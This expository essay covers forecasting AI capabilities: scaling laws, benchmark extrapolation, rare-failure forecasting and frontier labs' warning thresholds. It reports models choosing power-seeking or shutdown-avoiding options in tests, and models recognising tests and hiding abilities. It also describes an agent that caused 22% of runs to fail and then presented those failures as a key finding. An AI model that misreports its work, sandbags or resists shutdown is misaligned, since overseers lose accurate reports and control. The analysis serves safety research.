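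*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, published by Clark, Etzioni and colleagues in September 2019, reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade exam and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade exam. The contest used different questions, so the 32-point gap between its 59.3% and Aristo's 91.6% is not an exact measure of progress, but a forecaster projecting a steady trend from the earlier results would not have expected a score above 90% so soon.

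Most of the jump came from language models built elsewhere. Google released BERT in October 2018, and Facebook released an improved version, RoBERTa, in July 2019. Both had learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text before the Aristo team trained them further on exam questions. On the eighth-grade exam, each of Aristo's older methods scored below 70% alone, while the component based on RoBERTa scored about 88%. Combining all the components raised the score by only about three more points.

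The outside models do not account for all of that difference of almost 20 points, because the team also gave them relevant passages from its science texts, and its older methods would have scored somewhat higher combined than alone. But the new models brought Aristo near 90% within a year of BERT's release, which years of work on the older methods had not done.

The Regents exams were a fair target for a program meant to pass them, but Aristo's score on them also overstated how well it could answer science questions in general. It scored only about 65% on a set the institute had built from questions that simpler programs got wrong.

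### Trends that depend on a method

All three projects had clear targets and frequent measurements, but only Watson's progress curve was a good guide to when the project would succeed. After late 2007, Watson's team kept the same basic design and improved it in small steps, so past progress helped predict future progress. Todai Robot's curve flattened when its methods reached their limits in reading. Aristo's curve rose suddenly when its team adopted a method from outside the project.

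No one could have predicted either language-model breakthrough from a project's own curve, just as Rémi Coulom could not have foreseen AlphaGo from earlier Go programs. Forecasters can partly compensate by following results elsewhere in the field. In late 2018, BERT's scores on other reading tests were a better sign of what Aristo would soon achieve than Aristo's own past results. No comparable sign existed when Arai's team stopped in November 2016, because the network design that BERT was based on did not appear until June 2017.

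The direction of the error also depends on how the forecaster interprets a plateau. Arai's team could reasonably conclude that its own methods would not pass the exam. But four years of mock exams could not show that computers would stay poor at reading, because that also depended on methods nobody had tried yet.

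## Predicting a larger language model from smaller ones

Unlike the Aristo team, an AI lab that trains language models can keep its method fixed and change only the scale, which makes its forecasts the closest in AI to a controlled experiment. The lab trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results, records the prediction for a much larger model, and then trains that model.

### Training loss and its curve

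A language model learns by predicting text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

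When a lab trains models well, their loss usually falls along a smooth curve as the computing power used in training, *C*, increases:

*L*(*C*) = *a* · *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing the lab used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant *a* sets how much loss there is to remove, and *b* sets how quickly extra computing removes it.

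Suppose a lab trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, and their losses are 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 80% of the previous gain, all the gains together add up to 0.40/(1 − 0.8), or 2.00. So *a* is 2.00, *c* is 1.00, and *b* is 0.097, the value for which 10^(−*b*) equals 0.8. A model trained with a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest small model, should then have a loss of

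2.00 · 0.8⁶ + 1.00 = 1.52

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.29 instead of 2.28, the same calculation would have given 1.61. An error of 0.01 in one small run changes the forecast by more than 0.08, so a lab needs precise measurements and more than three runs.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI did this because a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to adjust by trial and error, and because a loss far from the curve would have been a sign that something had gone wrong.

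OpenAI says the formula predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve. But OpenAI gives no figure for the error, and it kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python. For a group of problems, it found roughly that

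−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *α* · *C*^(−*k*)

where the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

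This is a success, but the method works only for problems that every small model can solve at least once in many attempts, because a model that never succeeds gives no pass rate to extrapolate. The 15 problems that OpenAI left out were therefore the ones on which GPT-4 was most likely to show an ability that smaller models lacked. GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole set, but OpenAI published no forecast of that score.

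On one task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolation would have got the direction of change wrong. The model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, when the result suggests the opposite. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had followed that pattern, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI listed this among the abilities that remain hard to predict. It said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

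### How a score can make progress look sudden

OpenAI's use of the logarithm of the pass rate helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right and has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right | −ln of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 7.1 |
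| 80% | 1.2% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

A test that gives credit only for perfect answers would show almost no progress as the chance per token rose from 70% to 80%, and then a large jump. The last column falls steadily throughout, so a forecaster can extend it. But measuring it takes many attempts, about 1,250 for each success when the chance per token is 70%.

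Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, result from the score in this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that a different score can remove some jumps, but they cite later work in which others remained.

A smoother score also doesn't change how well a system must perform to be ready. A program that is 95% correct is useless to someone who needs it to work, so the all-or-nothing score measures readiness. The smooth score is useful because a forecaster can extrapolate it and then convert the result into an all-or-nothing score.

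*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 15%, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change as well as that of the right one, and can't work this out from the loss on the right answer.

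### Which tasks follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues also measured how often task scores follow the expected curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several large collections of text. On a well-behaved task, a model's score, *y*, depends on its loss, *x*, through

*y* = *a* · exp(*c* · *x*) + *b*

with a new set of constants for each task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted this closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

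The curve also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the loss was measured on C4's web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. A lab could therefore predict its loss perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about a task.

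Small differences between experiments could also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and showed three where the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

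The BoolQ result suggests that a careful lab might do better than 39%, since some of the irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues expect better techniques to help. Researchers looked for better formulas in two papers published later in 2025. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which models write out their answers, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the material a model receives in its prompt. A lab would still have to check that a new formula holds for its own models and tasks.

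Averages over many tasks are easier to predict, because irregularities partly cancel out. David Owen found in 2024 that computing power predicted models' overall performance on a large collection of tests, but not their performance on single tasks. Such predictions can help a lab estimate how capable its next model will be in general, but they are less useful for a specific ability, such as finding a way to break into a computer system.

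### A forecast of agents' scores for January 2026

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's method on the leading models because most labs no longer publish how much computing power they use. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates instead in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In February 2025 they forecast how well *agents*, language models that use tools to carry out longer tasks, would do about a year later.

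Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from a model's rating to its test score:

rating = *c* · date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* · rating + *f*)))

The S-shape keeps the score between 0 and 1, and lets it rise fastest in the middle.

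Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. Predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the date to predict a model's Arena rating, and the rating to predict its score, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Replacing the Arena rating with a combined score from other benchmarks reduced it to 8.2. They still chose the Arena rating because it was available for nearly all the leading models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, however, so the backtest was weak evidence of how accurate a forecast nearly a year ahead would be.

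The result also depended heavily on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and well-tuned agents. The other two tests were Cybench, on computer security, and RE-Bench, on engineering for AI research, where a score of 1 equals the experts' baseline. They had no RE-Bench results from well-tuned agents.

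| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Well-tuned agent, January 2026 | Forecast date for a high score, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two tests assume a well-tuned agent.

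The SWE-bench forecast for well-tuned agents was fairly accurate. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models' progress, the last milestone on that test before January 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, about six points below the forecast of 87%. Pimpale and colleagues expected the score to climb from 87% to 90% in about two months, so on their curve the shortfall equals roughly three months of progress. A forecast of no progress beyond 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low.

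More surprisingly, the forecast was slightly too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it ignored a new type of model that reasons at length before answering, and such models did arrive. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the forecast assumed scores could reach 100%. If some of the test's problems are faulty, scores will level off below that.

The 54% forecast is harder to score because it applies only to one set of tools. The evidence on the Cybench forecast is indirect. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions that forecasters in a separate survey significantly underestimated progress on the test in 2025. This suggests that the 66% forecast was too low, but doesn't prove it, because the survey forecasts came from a different group. The range for RE-Bench covers nearly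 eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A lab may also have to extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the billions that a public model receives. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 900 queries without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 300, which would still allow 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

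*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the request looks harmless to a tester who tries it once.

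The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Then, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* · *n*^(−*β*)

which has the same form as the loss formula, without the floor. Jones and colleagues estimate *A* and *β* from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in rarity, the top query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 about 1.7%. The most effective query in the test would work about once in 10,000 attempts, but a deployment 100 times larger should contain one that works about once in 60.

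Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used a small sample of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample, then measured the actual value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

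Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 3,000. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. It still did better than fitting a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the queries, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%, and underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

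Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice scenarios, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. They used a small test to predict the highest probability that the model would choose such an option under any of the instructions, and were off by five percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had not preferred the bad option under any instructions in the small test.

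All the outcomes came from simulated deployments, which were at most 1,000 times the size of the test and drew their queries from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers may find new methods when old ones fail, as KataGo's adversaries did. A forecast based on past queries can therefore understate the risk.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Even an accurate forecast of a test score does not establish whether the model can do the job. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks favour clean tasks with definite answers because developers need to grade the results quickly and automatically. It gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on GDPval soon after the test was released, yet the economic effects of AI remained modest.

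In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed all three. He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for rebuilding an interactive economic model, 5% for writing a publishable article, and 10% for transferring a finished article to two websites. He expected the chance of success to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. These forecasts will be easy to score because each has a specific task, date and probability.

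Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders judged the results against the points they would expect an employee to get right, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

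Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. All of the work would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it.

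Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the standard for staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Astra matched it.

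Both companies' best scores on the index had risen by about eight points since the October round. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's graded work improved by 17 points in that time and the other's did not improve. Some of that difference may be chance, because there were so few tasks. But the index can also hide real differences in what models are good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier Astra 166 overall and Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable led by 167 to 164.

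An average of 82% is also further from readiness than it looks, for the same reason that a 20-token answer is hard to get completely right. If a piece of work had 20 requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet them all only about 2% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but small improvements to an already high average could still greatly increase the share of work that is usable.

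The Remote Labor Index applies this stricter standard to whole projects, with human judges deciding whether an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%. Epoch AI dropped one of its own tasks, basic chart-making, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

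## How labs turn evaluation trends into warnings

A lab doesn't need to know exactly when a model will gain a dangerous ability if it has enough warning to prepare safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Most set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how much forecasting this approach involves.

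### What the three policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

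Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail the tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold, so it does not name them. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs all the evidence. Between reports, it analyses some models that only its own staff use and any new public model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

The research threshold requires the most forecasting. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The second condition concerns the rate of improvement, whereas Keeney's hurdles for Waymo were levels to reach. A change in rate is hard to detect quickly. Three months after the pace doubles, models are only three months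 ahead of the old trend, and one early release could produce the same gap.

The word "expect" matters because a lab that waited to observe the change would act late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic has also changed the threshold's definition. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and in July it excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Changes like these can shift a forecast date even if the data stay the same.

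OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that has one. A "Critical" ability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI chooses "indicator" scores on automated tests in advance. If a model reaches one, OpenAI investigates more thoroughly, for example with outside experts or laboratory studies.

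Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to building a forecast into a test. For each critical level of ability, the company sets an "alert threshold" to flag a model that may reach that level before the next full assessment. To set the threshold, the company has to estimate how much models will improve in the meantime. It calls the margin a "safety buffer", and says it may test more often or adjust the alert if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also update the threshold if a model triggers the alert but is still far from the critical level. Updating the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but a lab in a hurry to release a model could misuse this option.

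| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No fixed test; an argument from all the evidence | Indicator scores, then a deeper investigation | Alert thresholds |
| When it assesses models | Every three to six months, plus extra analyses of some new models | Before releasing a frontier model, and after unexpectedly large gains | Before the first external release of a frontier model, and after material changes |
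| Published size of the margin | None | None | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

At all three companies, insiders make the final judgement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic does require an outside review if its models have crossed the research threshold and it has removed important information from the public report. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent critique, calls the framework's governance section thin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI generally does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

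None of the three policies requires a dated forecast with a probability. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a warning came too late, but they cannot check whether a lab's margins are usually about the right size.

### Earlier rules based on computing power

The first versions of these policies tied testing to growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A lab that trains with three times the computing power and uses it three times as efficiently has increased its effective compute ninefold.

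Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the purposes of its first framework and planned tests after any increase of more than twofold. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If a model reached its warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests.

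Much of the sixfold buffer could disappear between tests. On the compute rule alone, a model just short of Anthropic's warning level at one test could have four times the effective compute at the next, leaving a factor of only 1.5 before the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate in Anthropic's current policy, the model would cover that remaining distance in about two months.

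Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The February 2026 rewrite introduced the Risk Reports.

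The one real advantage of the old rules was that faster growth in computing automatically led to more frequent tests. But a compute buffer works only if a dangerous ability rises predictably with compute, and Lourie and colleagues' results for ordinary tests make that doubtful. The newer policies avoid false precision by relying on judgement, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab left a large enough safety margin.

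### How low the warning line must be

An invented example shows what a margin has to cover. Suppose a test score has no upper limit and doubles every six months. The lab believes the ability becomes dangerous somewhere between 100 and 1,000, but cannot narrow the range further. By the formula for a date error, a factor of ten in the threshold shifts the date by

6 · log₂(10) ≈ 20 months

If today's score is 25, the ability could become dangerous in 12 months or in 32.

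The lab also needs three months to finish its tests and install safeguards. In that time the score rises by a factor of 2^(3/6), or 1.41. To be ready even if the danger begins at 100, the lowest plausible threshold, the lab must start when the score reaches 100/1.41, or 71. The highest plausible threshold is about 14 times this warning line. The model will reach that line in nine months.

This assumes that the lab notices at once. If it tests only at intervals, the score may cross the line just after a test and keep rising until the next one. With a lowest plausible threshold *M*, a response time *r*, a testing interval *i* and a doubling time *D*, the warning line is

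*W* = *M* · 2^(−(*r* + *i*)/*D*)

| Assumptions | Warning line |
|---|---|
| Continuous testing, three months to respond | 71 |
| Tests every three months, three months to respond | 50 |
| Tests every six months, three months to respond | 35 |
| Tests every six months, five months to respond | 28 |
| Tests every six months, three months to respond, score doubles every three months | 12.5 |

The last row shows why a fixed line becomes unsafe when progress speeds up. A lab that set its line at 35 and then saw the doubling time fall to three months could be more than four months late. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the doubling time in this way.

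Caution can also make a lab act too early. If the danger begins at 1,000, a lab that acts at 71 has its safeguards ready 20 months before it needs them, mostly because it doesn't know the threshold. If researchers could narrow the estimate of the threshold from a factor of ten to a factor of two, the range of dates would shrink from 20 months to six. Responding instantly would let the lab wait only three months longer before acting.

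### Why a product forecast is a poor model

Product teams usually err by promising too much too soon, as Waymo's and Tesla's chief executives did. Customers then wait longer than they expected, which is annoying but rarely disastrous. But if a lab expects a dangerous ability in two years and it arrives in one, the lab may have no safeguards in place. It should therefore plan for a date early in its forecast range, while a product team would normally announce one near the middle or later.

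The commercial incentives also differ, because a company gains by telling investors that its product is nearly ready but may have to delay a release if it finds that a dangerous ability is near. The lab still has to build the safeguards, though, and the usual optimism applies to its estimate of when they will be ready. If the lab in the example needs five months for safeguards that it expected to finish in three, its warning comes two months too late.

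Reliability matters less for many kinds of harm than for useful products. A driverless car that completes 1% of its trips is useless, but a program that breaks into a computer in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Hackers can often retry easily and see at once whether an attack worked. Someone growing a virus may lose weeks with each failure, so reliability matters more in biology. The right threshold for a warning therefore depends on how hard it is to try again as well as on the success rate.

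When a lab's tests don't draw out a model's full ability, the measured curve is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out an ability than the lab did, and it tries to allow for this in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder there than it does. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. If the tests in the invented example captured only half of the model's real ability, the lab would have to halve its warning line, which would bring the warning forward by six months.

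A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave more cautiously than it would in use, a problem that road tests don't have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale. If each new model recognised tests more often than the last, measured ability could level off while actual ability kept rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

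A lab's staff may use a model for months before its release, so a warning timed to the launch date may come too late. This matters most for sabotage and automated research, which need no outside user. Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk" internal uses for these risks, but for weapons and hacking it requires safeguards against misuse only on external release. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed. In the example, the score would rise by another 12% during those 30 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, to give the lab time to test the model before it could speed up research.

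### Warnings that come too early

The opposing argument is that tests leave out much of what makes causing harm difficult. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence through repeated failures. A model may answer every written question correctly without supplying any of these. Test scores would then cross the warning line long before the model became dangerous, and the lab would restrict legitimate researchers for little benefit.

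Labs have set some thresholds too low. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company decided that that level of ability did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups had little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

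About 5% of the group with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without, which was not a significant difference. This supports the view that written tests exaggerate the danger from novices, at least with the models of mid-2025.

The trial's result leaves open the possibility that the models helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models, although chance could explain the gap. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the whole set of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had, to have an 80%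 chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which novices with and without models scored about the same. The two studies are compatible if models help people plan an experiment much more than they help them carry it out. A lab that relied only on the computer-based results would probably have warned too early about novices. But physical skill is less of a barrier for trained biologists, and it is no barrier to most hacking or to sabotage by an AI system, so the trial doesn't justify raising the warning lines for those risks.

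Laboratory trials can also help AI labs set the threshold, as customers' records helped Hewlett-Packard interpret its test results. Field records for biological weapons would have to come from their use, so trials with harmless substitutes are the nearest equivalent. But these trials are slow. This one was published about six months after it took place, and a score that doubles every six months would have doubled in that time. A lab could use such a trial to work out which test scores correspond to real help in the laboratory, but it would still need faster tests to see how close its newest model was to the threshold.

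## Labs' forecasts of dangerous capabilities set against events

OpenAI and Anthropic's public statements about dangerous capabilities since 2025 form a short record. It includes forecasts, made before a company has tested the model in question, and classifications, which are decisions about a model it has already trained. A classification can mean that tests confirmed the capability, or only that the company could not rule it out and took precautions.

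| Date | Statement | Kind | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stronger weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Precaution after testing | Anthropic still treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower weapons threshold in September 2026 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI expects coming models to reach High in biology | Forecast without a date | OpenAI treated a product as High in July 2025, as a precaution |
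| October 2025 | OpenAI aims for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Dated goal | OpenAI declared it met on 6 September 2026 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Dated goal | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | OpenAI prepares for any new model to reach High in hacking | Warning without a date | OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution |
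| August 2026 | OpenAI finds that its Astra model may be Critical in hacking | Preliminary test result | Tighter security for work on Astra |
| November 2026 | Anthropic judges Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher weapons threshold | Classification after testing | No later result yet |
| November 2026 | Anthropic declares its research threshold met | Decision based on a forecast | Too early to judge |

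Only the two research goals had dates. The June 2025 forecast could never have failed outright, because OpenAI could always have said that the next model would fulfill it.

### Biology

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach its High level, which for biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI put its existing models, including o3, below that level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). He did not say which ones or how likely this was.

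Twenty-nine days after the forecast, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI's safety report called this a precaution and said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The forecast therefore correctly predicted OpenAI's decision, but it is much less clear whether it was right about the model's ability, since the randomized trial with novices that summer found no significant benefit from language models in a real laboratory.

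OpenAI may also have known much about the next models when it made the forecast. It runs biology tests during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of a model's abilities, and a model released in July would have been far along in development by mid-June, so a correct forecast one month ahead is weak evidence that the company could make one a year ahead.

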